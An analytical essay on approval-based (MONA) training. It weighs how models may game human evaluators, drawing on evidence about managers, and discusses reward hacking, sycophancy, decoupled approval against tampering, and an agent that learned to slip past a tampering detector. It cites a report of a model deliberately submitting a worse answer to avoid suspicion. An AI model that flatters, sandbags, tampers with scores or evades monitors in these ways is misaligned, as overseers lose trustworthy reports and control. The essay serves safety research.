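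Seeing more of the action can also make the evaluator easier to influence, which is seldom a problem with an earnings figure. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo, in which an AI plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. If the evaluator reads the propaganda, she may be persuaded by it and approve, but if she doesn't, she can't judge how the novel would affect other readers. Her position here is more like that of a supervisor whose staff can flatter him while showing him their work than that of an investor.

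The third premise, that the judged party knows more than the evaluator, was often false in the experiments on MONA. In the coding task, for example, the evaluator was a stronger programmer than the model it judged. But the premise should become true for the models that MONA is meant to make safe. In Byrnes's example of a car lidar project, the AI proposes buying a $225 document on laser safety, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. Auditors would probably approve. But the AI may already know the answer from something else it has read, in which case the purchase wastes money while appearing diligent. The auditors can ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but this is a poor guide to whether the AI is unsure.

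The gap can grow as a project goes on. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel for bolts. An auditor who hasn't followed the design can't easily tell whether the question matters. Because the AI optimizes only for the audit, the auditor would need to be able to pick the useful question out of thousands of similar ones.

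Managers also gain private knowledge as they work, so the evidence about people seems to apply well here. AI developers may have one advantage over boards, because they can monitor a model's internal activity and boards cannot do the same with chief executives. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic's monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of the evaluator, although the model had not mentioned evaluation in its reasoning. But detecting that a model is thinking about its evaluator does not show whether it is really unsure about laser safety.

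### How training reinforces manipulation nobody intended

A finance chief who postpones research to meet a forecast does so knowingly, but training can produce the same kind of behaviour in a model even if neither the model nor any person decided on it.

Suppose that 1% of the travel assistant's hotel descriptions leave out a nearby building site because the assistant writes a little differently each time. These descriptions score 0.8 on average, while those that mention the building site score 0.7. Suppose also that each round of training scales each kind's share of the descriptions in proportion to its score. After one round, 1.14% of the descriptions leave out the building site. After 35 rounds, more than half do. This happens even though the evaluator never meant to reward the omission and the assistant had no plan to deceive her.

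A habit can spread even when the evaluator doesn't respond to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait based on how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers made a second trait correlate with quality. During training, the second trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If the assistant's best bookings happened to come with confident explanations, training could make it more confident in general, including about its bad bookings.

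Byrnes describes how training can make small faults grow. A model does something slightly manipulative, nobody notices, and the higher score makes the behaviour more common. Later versions of the behaviour are bolder and better hidden, and they score well too. One-step training stops this only where the reward for the manipulation comes in later steps.

So training doesn't require intention, but it has a limitation that people don't. According to the same simulation study, a trait can't spread if no action ever displays it. A finance chief can think of an accounting trick she has never tried, calculate what it will bring in and use it once, but training can't reinforce a trick until the model has performed it. A model that only follows habits may therefore miss manipulations that a manager would quickly find.

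An executive may obey a clawback rule because she can imagine losing her bonus, even if the company has never taken one back. A model with no idea of an evaluator can't be deterred in advance, so a penalty affects it only when the evaluator catches the unwanted behaviour during training and lowers the score. We can therefore learn little about such a model from evidence that rules change managers' behaviour by making them afraid of being caught.

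These differences shrink if the model is a reward-seeker. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses simple cases to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. An AI playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. It was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. In another case, a model sees that it could cheat on software tests but decides against it because it expects an evaluator would notice. That model is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It resembles an executive under a clawback rule, because the threat of a penalty deters it only while it expects someone to check.

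Some models have already managed impressions in ways similar to human managers. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The company that spread an unexpected $400 million gain over ten quarters also made its results look more ordinary than they were.

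The o3 experiment resembles the one on Chinese civil servants. In both, researchers changed what the subjects believed about their evaluator, and the subjects changed their behaviour accordingly. The early o3 snapshot responded much less than the late one, so the fourth premise may become more accurate as training continues, at least for models that respond as o3 did.

A reward-seeker can still misjudge what its evaluator wants. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise that it is being tested, yet conclude that the test rewards obedience when it is meant to check whether the model refuses dangerous instructions. People make similar mistakes, as when a yes-man misreads his boss's opinion and loses the bonus he wanted.

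### Byrnes's objection to the employee comparison

Byrnes thinks that anyone who finds this training similar to managing an employee has misunderstood it. He accepts that employees may not care whether a project succeeds, but he asks readers to imagine one who sincerely believes, whenever she is about to send an email, that the world will end just before she presses the button. She believes her boss will then judge the unsent email at the gates of heaven and send her to heaven or hell according to how sensible it looks. When she presses the button and the world carries on, she starts another email and believes the same thing about that one.

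Byrnes concludes that no ordinary employee, however lazy or corrupt, optimises only for how the next step would look in an audit. Employees know that they will see their boss next week, that a performance review is coming, and that the person they are writing to may reply.

This is a good objection to some uses of the comparison. The executives who did favours for analysts were managing relationships that would last for years, which Byrnes's employee would have no reason to do.

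But a comparison can be useful without matching the whole relationship. Prendergast's yes-man writes one report and collects one bonus, and the argument doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards. People also face one-off evaluations in real life. A builder bidding for work from a client he will never meet again has good reason to exaggerate the quality of his materials, and most clients would trust him less than a builder who hoped for repeat business. Removing future dealings takes away some reasons to manipulate, but it also takes away the wish to keep a good reputation, which keeps many people fairly honest.

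In his picture of the employee at the gates of heaven, Byrnes assumes that the training worked as intended and produced a model that cares only about its next audit. But elsewhere in the same post, he argues that a capable AI trained this way would probably develop some longer-term desires. Such an AI would be more like a real employee, so the evidence about careers would apply to it after all.

### Which findings carry over

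The findings about people separate according to what each one depends on:

| Finding about people | Condition for it to apply to one-step approval |
|---|---|
| Lecturers can earn high ratings without teaching more that lasts | The evaluator can't judge later results well. Nobody needs to intend anything |
| Employees repeat what the boss already believes | The model can guess the evaluator's opinion, and the evaluator has no better check on the work |
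| Managers cut investments that investors can't see | The evaluator can't see what the model gave up |
| Civil servants direct their efforts at a known evaluator | The model can tell who or what is evaluating it, or training uses the same evaluator often enough for the model to learn its tastes |
| Executives lower forecasts or do favours to make later evaluations easier | The model has longer-term goals from some other source, or developers select models on later results |
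| Managers obey rules because they fear a penalty | The model reasons about being caught, or the evaluator catches it often enough during training |

The first finding has the weakest condition. If the US Air Force Academy trained a tutoring model on its students' ratings, the model would learn whatever earned high ratings, even though it had no career. In calculus, this might leave students worse prepared for later courses, if the model followed the same pattern as human lecturers. The finding about lowered forecasts has the strictest condition, and MONA was designed to make that finding irrelevant.

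The magnitudes measured in studies of people don't carry over to trained models. Almost 80% of finance executives agreed that they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target, but that figure reflects their pay, their careers and the accounting rules they work under, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model would make a hidden sacrifice to win approval. Studies of people can suggest what behavior to look for in a model, but measuring how much of it there is requires tests on models.

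The shift from accounting tricks to real cuts is harder to place in the table, because new methods arise differently in managers and in trained models. A manager who can no longer adjust her accounts looks for another way to meet the forecast. Training can reinforce another method only after the model happens to use it and scores well. This happened in the study by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot stopped lying about completed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. So relocation carries over when the model already uses a second method occasionally. A reward-seeking model could look for a second method deliberately, as a manager does.

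## When approval resists gaming

Anyone who uses MONA has to decide where the approval comes from, and this decision largely determines how easily a model can game the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six options. They expect each option in this table to earn the model more reward than the one above it, but to make training less safe.

| Where the approval comes from | What it lets back in |
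|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step | Little beyond her own misjudgements |
| She predicts how useful the step will be if the model carries on | Steps that look useful to her and aren't |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | Hacks that the forecaster foresees and doesn't mention |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward she gets | Hacks that she completes without noticing |
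| The model finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The model finishes the task for real, and the evaluator credits each step with the later rewards | Everything that ordinary RL allows |

With the safest option, the travel assistant's evaluator asks whether its list would help her book the trip herself. A thin list wouldn't help, so it earns no extra approval, but a clever plan that she couldn't carry out earns none either. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be better for her to predict how useful the step will be if the model continues the work, because people can usually judge a plan more easily than make one. Their main experiments used this kind of approval.

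A prediction market may forecast better than the evaluator and still be less safe. Its traders bet on the final score and have no reason to report whether the model deserves it. In the loan task, they might notice hints of nationality in a summary, expect a high score and bet on it. The evaluator would see only the high price and approve the summary.

An evaluator who finishes the task herself blocks any hack that she would almost never complete, but the model can still steer her towards one. For example, if the model gives her a list with too few requirements, she might book the first flight that meets them, and the booking would score 1.0 against that list. If the model finishes the task in a simulator, its incentives are almost the same as under ordinary RL, except that it can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

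### Loan approval from simulated decisions

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the less safe ways to compute approval in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which accepted or rejected the application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training still covered one step at a time. Because the copy was frozen, it could not learn to coordinate with the model being trained.

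Reward hacking returned anyway. When the team changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed, so the summaries must have conveyed nationality, which the model had learned to do through their tone. A transcript from the ordinary RL model shows how this can work. The applicant is a teacher who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. When she is Welsh, the model writes that she has a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When only her nationality is changed to English, it writes that she has "very little disposable income". Neither summary mentions nationality. The frozen copy could respond to such hints without a secret code because they would influence most readers.

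Training rewarded this because the recorded answers always followed nationality. A neutral summary could therefore earn at most 0.4 on average, while one whose tone always led the copy to the recorded answer would earn 1.0. One-step training credited the summary for this difference because the approval already included it.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as multi-step reward hacking, but elsewhere in the paper they call a very similar strategy "single-step" because it works on an untrained decision-maker. Either way, the fault in the approval came from the outcome measure. If the recorded answers had been fair, the same simulation would have rewarded fair summaries. The experiment therefore shows that a short optimisation horizon gives little protection when approval is calculated from a flawed outcome score. It doesn't show that simulating outcomes is harmful in itself.

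### Whether useful approval has to predict consequences

Ngo argued in 2020 that this kind of problem is hard to avoid, because to train a capable model, an evaluator has to approve actions based on the outcomes she expects. She is then working out an outcome reward in her head, so any mistake she would make about the outcome also affects her approval.

Ngo doubts that an evaluator can predict the useful consequences of an action without also predicting, and falling for, the manipulative ones. In one of his examples, a model designs a rocket and makes particular nuts and bolts months before anyone needs them. To reward it for making the right ones, the evaluator must foresee the design in great detail. Engineering usually tolerates less error than persuasion, so he thinks a forecast good enough to judge the bolts would probably also reproduce whatever the model was going to write to win her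 over.

He also gave a formal argument. For any approval score M, there is a reward R that leads ordinary RL to the same best behaviour:

R = M(present action) − γ·M(best next action)

In the travel assistant example, the evaluator scores the thorough list 0.8 and the booking that follows it 0.5. She scores the thin list 0.6 and its booking 1.0. With γ = 1, the formula gives the thorough list a reward of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the thin list 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The booking is the last step, so its reward is its score. The totals are 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for the thorough list and −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6 for the thin one. Ordinary RL now favors the thorough list, as one-step training does.

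The formula subtracts whatever a step would gain by raising the next step's score. Few designers would choose such a reward unless they already had the approval scores, and Shah asked why anyone who had the scores would convert them into this reward, since the model would then have to work out again which step deserved the credit. The argument does establish that one-step training is only as safe as its scores. But Ngo noted that the equivalence fails if the model can tamper with the scoring, because ordinary RL then teaches it to seek out chances to tamper, while one-step training teaches it only to take the chances it happens to meet.

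Shah's main reply was that a slightly wrong approval score is unlikely to encourage a model to seize money, computing power or freedom from interruption, because the evaluator would have to approve of the seizure itself. A slightly wrong reward can encourage it, because these things help with almost any long-term goal.

Ngo answered with the example of a reward for collecting berries, which encourages a model to gain power because power helps it collect more. An evaluator who approves whatever she expects to produce more berries encourages the same thing. Shah said the evaluator would disapprove once she saw the model trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that an evaluator who can notice this can also write a penalty for it into a reward. He added that a small error in how she judges can affect many scores. For instance, if she overrates one final result, she will overrate every step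 that leads to it.

Shah also thinks people are better at judging actions than at specifying rewards. No one watching the AI circle for points in the boat race would have approved. Ngo accepts that approval comes naturally when people already know what they want the model to do, but he expects it to be much harder when the model has to find new strategies.

By the end, Shah and Ngo disagreed mainly about whether people can judge actions without estimating the consequences. Shah conceded that an evaluator training a more intelligent model would probably have to focus on consequences, but he expected evaluators to have enough help to stay ahead of the model. Ngo thought the answer would depend on how that help worked.

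The later experiments give some support to both Ngo and Shah. The simulated loan decisions illustrate Ngo's worry, because the forecast brought the outcome score's flaw into the approval. The coding task supports Shah, because a slight preference for fuller tests was enough to prevent the hack. Neither experiment tested the most important case, in which the model understands the task better than its evaluator.

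Ngo's view has prevailed on one practical point. Shah had suggested that an evaluator could watch a whole attempt and then approve or reject each action in it. Ngo objected that if the actions together misled the evaluator about the result, she would approve all of them. Shah agreed that she shouldn't wait that long if manipulation was the concern. Shah is the senior author of the MONA paper, which rules out approval based on observed consequences.

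### Foreseeing the result but not the means

Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner and then narrowed it. Suppose a model proposes to set up a company that will make a large profit by fraud. An evaluator who foresees neither the profit nor the fraud has no reason to approve. If she foresees both, she will reject the plan. The danger arises when she foresees the profit but misses the fraud, because her approval then rewards the first step of a hack that she would condemn if she understood it.

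Better forecasting can therefore make approval less safe. An evaluator who gets better at predicting profits, but doesn't learn how companies make them, moves from the harmless case to the dangerous one.

Lindner accepted the reasoning but thought the dangerous case was uncommon. He found it hard to imagine someone who predicts the future well but doesn't see that the path to it is bad, though he agreed that a prediction market could behave this way. Filan suggested another case, in which a model hands the work to a second program or an organisation whose stated aim looks fine. The evaluator can tell that the program or organisation will achieve its aim, but not how. Lindner replied that the evaluator has then approved in advance anything that raises the outcome measure. He called this the key problem in designing approval and said the team had no general solution.

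His intuition is plausible for one person thinking a plan through, but less convincing for other kinds of evaluator. The investors in Stein's model forecast a company's profits correctly on average but can't see which investments its managers have cut. An automated evaluator could have the same weakness if developers trained it to predict results from past records. It might learn that thin lists tend to come before high booking scores, and approve such lists without modeling the cause.

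An evaluator could protect herself by giving no credit for a benefit unless she can explain what causes it. The travel assistant's evaluator would then approve a refundable fare, because she knows that conferences are sometimes rescheduled. She wouldn't approve a strange list just because a forecaster predicts it will work out well.

### Showing the evaluator what would happen

Evaluators who approve actions without seeing the outcomes can miss flattery that those outcomes would often expose. When the travel assistant describes a hotel beside a building site as "in a fast-changing quarter", the evaluator approves because she doesn't know about the noise. If she first saw a simulation of the stay, with drilling from seven every morning, she would probably rate the description lower. In 2025 Liang and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy in this way, by showing evaluators the simulated consequences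 of a model's actions before they give feedback.

Farquhar and colleagues think basing approval on hindsight is the wrong approach for very capable models, and cite their loan experiment as an example of how hindsight can fail. They would rather keep approval based on foresight and deal with flattery by improving evaluators' judgement, though they say every method proposed so far for improving that judgement has limits.

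The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Liang and colleagues address actions that look good but turn out badly, which a simulation can reveal. In the loan experiment, the outcome score itself was flawed. Approval came from comparing each simulated decision with the recorded answer, so nobody looked at the decisions themselves. An evaluator who saw matching Welsh and English applicants treated differently might have noticed the problem. The experiment is good evidence against automatically basing approval on a flawed outcome score, but it doesn't test approval by a person who has examined the simulation.

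Lindner mentioned another advantage of simulation when Filan imagined a model that makes a mildly intoxicating chemical. Someone who has already taken the chemical may happily approve of it, but she would be more suspicious if she watched a simulation of herself taking it and then approving, because she would still be sober.

Hindsight seems safe only if the model can't influence how the outcome is measured. Suppose a simulator plays out the trips that follow from the assistant's two lists. If it scores each booking against the list, the assistant has written the standard, and the thin list wins by 1.0 to 0.5. If it checks whether the traveller had slept and reached her talk on time, the thorough list should win. Even this better measure could fail if the simulated traveller believed everything in the itinerary, because the warm description of the hotel would sway her too.

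### Scoring an action that the model did not take

Some manipulation changes the evaluator, or the equipment that records her score, instead of making a proposal look better. For example, the travel assistant might send its evaluator a gift voucher, which puts her in a generous mood for whatever she scores next.

Scoring each proposal before anyone carries it out avoids this, but the evaluator has to be available at every step. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without making the model wait for her. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the model draws two actions at each step, independently from the same probability distribution. The model carries out one, the evaluator scores the other, and training uses only that score.

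Suppose a good flight deserves 0.8 and sending a voucher deserves 0.3, but the voucher adds 1 to whatever the evaluator scores next. If she scores the action that the model took, the voucher gets 1.3 and the flight gets 0.8, so training encourages vouchers. Now suppose she scores the separate action and the model sends a voucher half the time. The voucher adds 0.5 on average to both scores, which gives the flight 1.3 and the voucher 0.8. The flight scores 0.5 higher on average however often the model sends vouchers. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering raises every score by the same amount, the average training update is the same as with honest scores.

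The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, two versions | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
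| Decoupled approval, the same two versions | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Ordinary RL with scores that the agent couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

As Ngo had predicted, agents trained on one-step approval tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they did not go looking for one. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, even though the evaluator did not try to penalise it.

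The fall from 78% can't all be due to the shorter horizon, because the ordinary RL agent learned from rewards, while the others learned from the judgements of a network that had already mastered the task. The figures are also averages of only two training runs, except for ordinary RL, which had three runs that varied by 20 points.

Decoupling works less well against an action that specifically raises its own score. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing", and a persuasive description is one example. The evaluator reads the description when she scores the booking, so it raises that booking's score whether or not the assistant makes the booking. Decoupled approval would therefore discourage vouchers but not the phrase "fast-changing quarter". Similarly, hiding the evaluator's identity from the Chinese civil servants discouraged only efforts aimed at one person.

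The method also makes the evaluator's job harder, because she has to score actions the model didn't take and imagine what they would have led to.

### Judging the step without the model's account

A persuasive account matters less if the evaluator can check the work herself. Suppose her score is a weighted average of her own check and the impression that the model's account makes on her, with a weight w on her own check. She is comparing thorough tests with trivial ones that come with a persuasive note:

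| | Her own check | Impression from the account | Her score when w = 0.5 | Her score when w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trivial tests with a note | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The trivial tests score 1.0 − 0.3·w, which is more than 0.8 whenever w is below two-thirds. If her own check had given them only 0.4, the note would raise their score above 0.8 only when w was below one-third. So she can rely somewhat on the model's account when bad work is plainly bad, but she needs a much more independent check when bad work is hard to tell from good.

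The evaluator in the MONA coding task came close to resisting gaming. Its instructions required it to work out the right answer for each test from the exercise before checking whether the model's answer matched. A note from the model could hardly have changed that part of the score, but it might have changed the evaluator's opinion of whether ten correct tests were thorough enough.

The travel assistant's evaluator can check a fare or a flight time in the same way, but she depends on the assistant's account of an unrecorded phone call.

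### How large a step should be

The evaluator also has to be able to examine the whole step. Suppose a proposal contains one bad decision and she has time to check ten, chosen at random. She will find the bad one if the proposal contains ten decisions, but has only a 25% chance if it contains 40. Splitting the larger proposal into four steps would let her check everything only if she had four times as much time in total.

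Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that designers can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any step in which the model could do unacceptable harm. That might allow long steps for a weak model, but they expect the limit to be strict for one far more capable than people, and they don't know how strict. Lindner told Filan that developers could set the limit partly by working out how a model might cause harm in a given time, and partly by testing how well their evaluators perform on steps of different lengths. For example, he suggested letting a research agent work for an hour and judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

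Time can be a misleading measure, though, because a step lasts until the model gets a score or a response. A model takes one step when it thinks for five hours and then proposes an email, which the evaluator may easily read. It also takes one step when it spends a second starting a program that runs for a month. Uesato and colleagues raise this problem for high-level actions, where one instruction can set off a long series of smaller actions that includes tampering.

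Very small steps are hard to judge too. If the evaluator had to score each web page that the travel assistant opened, every page would look harmless and few would look obviously useful. She can judge a proposed itinerary more easily. Uesato and colleagues similarly point out that people can judge a robot's choice of destination more naturally than commands to its individual motors.

Shorter steps do little against flattery. Filan observed that a model doesn't need long to corrupt its evaluator with flattery, and one sentence can be enough. A false claim is easier to find in a small step, but the evaluator still has to know it is false.

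### Evaluators who are weaker than the model

Gaming is harder to prevent when the model understands the work better than its evaluator does. Shah's defence of approval depends on giving the evaluator enough help to be the stronger party. In one proposal, *amplification*, the trained model itself assists her. In another, *debate*, two models argue against each other while she judges. Shah suggests treating the judge and one debater together as the evaluator of the other debater, because the first debater has a strong incentive to point out what its opponent has hidden.

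Debate should help the travel assistant's evaluator if the second model knows about the building site and she can confirm that it exists. It should help less when both models make claims that she can't check, because she may choose the more persuasive one. Lindner imagines combining MONA with this kind of help, but none of the MONA experiments did so. Showing both models the whole passage, a simpler kind of help, made a large difference in the reading task that Chandna and colleagues reran.

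A safeguard that works at first can also fail once a model trains against it. The tampering detector used by Uesato and colleagues caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector signalled possible tampering, and ended the episode when the signal was strong. The agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without producing a signal strong enough to end the episode.

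Farquhar and colleagues give a similar hypothetical. A model earns money by emailing malicious code, and its developers scan outgoing messages and penalise the model for any malicious code they find. Ordinary RL could teach the model to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that MONA wouldn't, because compressing the code would earn no extra approval. This seems right if compressing and sending are separate steps. If the model did both in one step, avoiding the penalty would raise that step's score, so MONA's one-step training would encourage compression too.

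Developers can avoid some gaming by keeping a check out of training and using it only to decide whether to release the model, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. The model then can't learn from the check's score. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, they are still selecting for models that pass, and some of those may pass by gaming the check.

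## What approval-based training costs in capability

A company that trains its models on approval may end up with a less useful product than a competitor that trains on results. Safety researchers call this difference an *alignment tax*. MONA can impose it in three ways. An evaluator may fail to recognise a good strategy when the model proposes it. Training ignores what happened after each step, so the model can't learn from outcomes that nobody predicted. And people, or other models, have to spend time judging the steps. Even so, approval can produce the better model when the rewards for results are flawed. In the MONA coding task, ordinary RL scored higher but wrote worse programs.

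### Strategies the evaluator would not choose

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as the expert whose judgement it uses, provided that the approval equals the reward she would go on to collect if she took over after the step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the travel assistant's evaluator is this expert, and that there are three ways of getting to Lisbon:

| Route | Value of the trip if she plans the rest | Value with the best possible planning |
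|---|---|---|
| Direct flight on the morning of the talk | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Flight the evening before | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Flight to a small airport | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The overseer takes the morning flight out of habit, so a model that imitated her would produce a trip worth 0.6. A model trained with MONA would choose the evening flight, worth at least 0.7, because she can see its advantages once the assistant proposes it. A model trained with ordinary RL on an accurate outcome score could discover that a fast train makes the small airport the best choice, and reach 0.9. The MONA model wouldn't choose that airport, because the overseer would never think of the train and so scores the airport at 0.5.

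The assistant could tell her about the train before she scores the route. That might recover the loss, but it would also let the assistant try to talk her into a bad route. Developers could instead train in rounds, basing approval in each round on how well the newly trained assistant would finish the trip. Each round's assistant would do at least as well as the last. But approval would become a better prediction of what the assistant can achieve by any means, and after enough rounds MONA would amount to ordinary RL.

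AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 is the usual example of a strategy that people would not have chosen. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make this move difficult or impossible to learn, because it depended on foresight that surprised human experts. Byrnes cites the same move in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, and adds that slow, thorough audits with help from AI would reduce this kind of capability loss but not eliminate it.

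Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that move 37 is a good example. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it. In the video of the match, he comes back and thinks hard, and he doesn't act like someone whose opponent has just blundered. The commentators found the move unusual but seemed to grasp the idea after seeing it, though Filan concedes that they didn't see why it was the best move. That matters because training favours a strange move only if the evaluator scores it above the ordinary ones. If a panel of professionals had found move 37 interesting but slightly preferred a conventional move, their scores would have trained AlphaGo to play the conventional one.

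He thinks Go openings provide better examples, because Go programs have overturned much of what people believed about them. Some of the programs' opening moves look wrong until someone plays out the next ten or so moves and finds that the obvious replies fail. An evaluator who looked ten moves ahead could therefore recognise many of these discoveries, and so could training with a window of about ten moves, even though a typical game lasts about 200.

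Filan proposed an experiment to measure the loss, starting with a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional. That program's estimate of who is winning would serve as the approval for training a new program, one move at a time. The experiment would show how far the new program surpasses the old one. Lindner thought this was a great proposal and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo already exist, though training one takes a lot of computing power.

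Go would be an unusually clean test because the reward for winning has no flaw to exploit. If the new program played worse than one trained with ordinary RL, the entire difference would be lost capability. But both players can see the whole board, so the experiment would reveal little about work in which the model knows things its evaluator doesn't.

### Whether judging is easier than inventing

Lindner expects MONA to produce systems well above human level anyway, because people are better at judging ideas than at inventing them. He told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea that he would not have come up with. His feedback could therefore train an agent that does better research than he does, and feedback from better researchers could improve it further. He thinks MONA could be good enough to provide many of the benefits, such as automating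 research on AI safety, though he doesn't claim it would match training on results when the reward is accurate or the developers are lucky.

Byrnes calls the loss of capability "potentially infinite", meaning that a system trained this way might never accomplish anything significant. His main reason is that the auditor hasn't been working on the project, so she can't easily tell which proposals would advance it. He expects the project to go much worse than if she had done it herself, unless each audit came close to redoing the project up to that point.

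Lindner has in mind research proposals, which can be explained in a few pages, whereas Byrnes has in mind engineering projects, where the hundredth step may make sense only to someone who remembers the first 99. Lindner's students also want their research to succeed, so they have presumably thrown out their worst ideas before he reads their proposals. Byrnes assumes an AI that doesn't care about the project and offers whatever will score best. If Lindner received a thousand proposals from people who cared only about pleasing him, he would probably find it much harder to pick out the good ones.

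They may also have different models in mind. Byrnes assumes a brain-like AI and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, much of it by people who wanted their work to succeed. It will often propose a sensible next step before any training on approval, so the evaluator only has to refine what it already does, which is far easier than teaching aeroplane design through audits alone. Byrnes thought that approval-based training might not reduce the capability of 2023's systems, and might even increase it. His argument therefore applies less to a model that gets most of its skill from human text than to one that gets most of it from reinforcement learning. As developers do more reinforcement learning, their models may become more like the kind he was worried about.

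Other cautious training methods also give up some capability. Some keep the original reward but avoid risks, for instance by handing over to a person when the system's predicted score is low. Quantilisation aims for a good score, perhaps the 90th percentile, instead of the highest one, because the highest scores probably come from hacks. Filan guessed that the risk-avoiding methods would lose more capability than MONA, and that quantilisation would lose less but be harder to set up. Lindner didn't think either MONA or quantilisation was clearly better in theory, since both have settings that trade capability for safety, and he wanted to see them compared in experiments.

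### Lessons from real results

A model trained with MONA can still respond to what happens during a task. If an airline cancels a flight, the travel assistant can read the notice and book another. But the cancellation doesn't train it to choose differently next time. Suppose it often books 50-minute connections at an airport where the passport queue takes an hour. Training on results would correct this after enough missed flights, even if nobody worked out why travellers were missing them. Under MONA, an evaluator who doesn't know about the queue will keep approving these connections, and the missed flights won't affect the training.

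She will probably hear about the queue eventually and give such connections lower scores. The assistant then learns this too, but only as much as she has understood. She also has to ask why bookings got good reviews. If she simply raised her scores for any kind of booking that had recently been reviewed well, she would again reward the assistant for influencing the reviews. Firms that sacrifice long-term value for quarterly earnings have a different problem, because they respond to results that arrive too early.

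The capability loss also affects steps taken to find something out, such as buying the laser-safety document in Byrnes's example, because the auditor can't tell whether the AI needs the answer. Much of research and engineering consists of finding things out, so this could matter more in practice than missing an occasional brilliant move.

Developers can recover some of these lessons with a longer optimisation horizon, which lets a model learn from consequences that appear quickly, such as a search that finds nothing. But training then also rewards any hack short enough to fit within that horizon, as in the MONA gridworld.

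### The work of judging every step

The amount of judging depends on task length, which is growing quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

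Splitting a 27-hour task into steps that would each take a person ten minutes would require 162 judgements per attempt. At five minutes each, the judging would take 13.5 hours, half the time a skilled person would need for the task itself. Judging a training run of only 1,000 attempts would take one person almost seven years of full-time work. If the answers are checkable, a program could score the final results for very little money.

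The evaluators also need to know what has happened so far. If a different person judged each step after reading all the earlier ones, the evaluators would read 13,203 steps in total for a single attempt. METR's tasks probably understate this problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, like work for a freelancer or a new employee. Most real work draws on previous conversations and unwritten knowledge, so an evaluator would have more to catch up on.

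The figure of 162 is rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, the range would be about 70 to 370 judgements. The growth rate was much more robust. Kinniment and colleagues find that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, tasks would be ten times as long after a year, and ten-minute steps would require about 1,600 judgements per attempt.

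Karnofsky's version of the proposal reduces the work by auditing only a small fraction of the steps. If evaluators judged one step in twenty, judging the 1,000 attempts would take 675 hours, but the model would get much less feedback from each attempt. Developers could also use the hour-long steps that Lindner suggested for a research agent. Each attempt would then need only 27 judgements, but each judgement would take longer and the model would have more opportunity to hack within a step.

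Using models as evaluators would save most of this labour, but it may not work well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations in METR's tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging ten minutes of programming is probably easier than either task. But developers most need approval for work that no program can check, where models' judgement seems weaker than their coding.

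Lindner agreed with Filan that MONA might need less computation for training, since it doesn't pass later scores back to earlier steps, but he thought providing the approval would probably require more resources than this saved. MONA also used data more efficiently in some experiments. The model got an immediate reward for a good first step, so it took such steps more often and spent more of its practice in promising situations.

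### A pilot with a learned evaluator

The most direct evidence on how imperfect approval affects capability comes from Heath's small pilot study in the camera gridworld. The study replaced the original's perfect approval with a learned evaluator made of two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to an intended attempt, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

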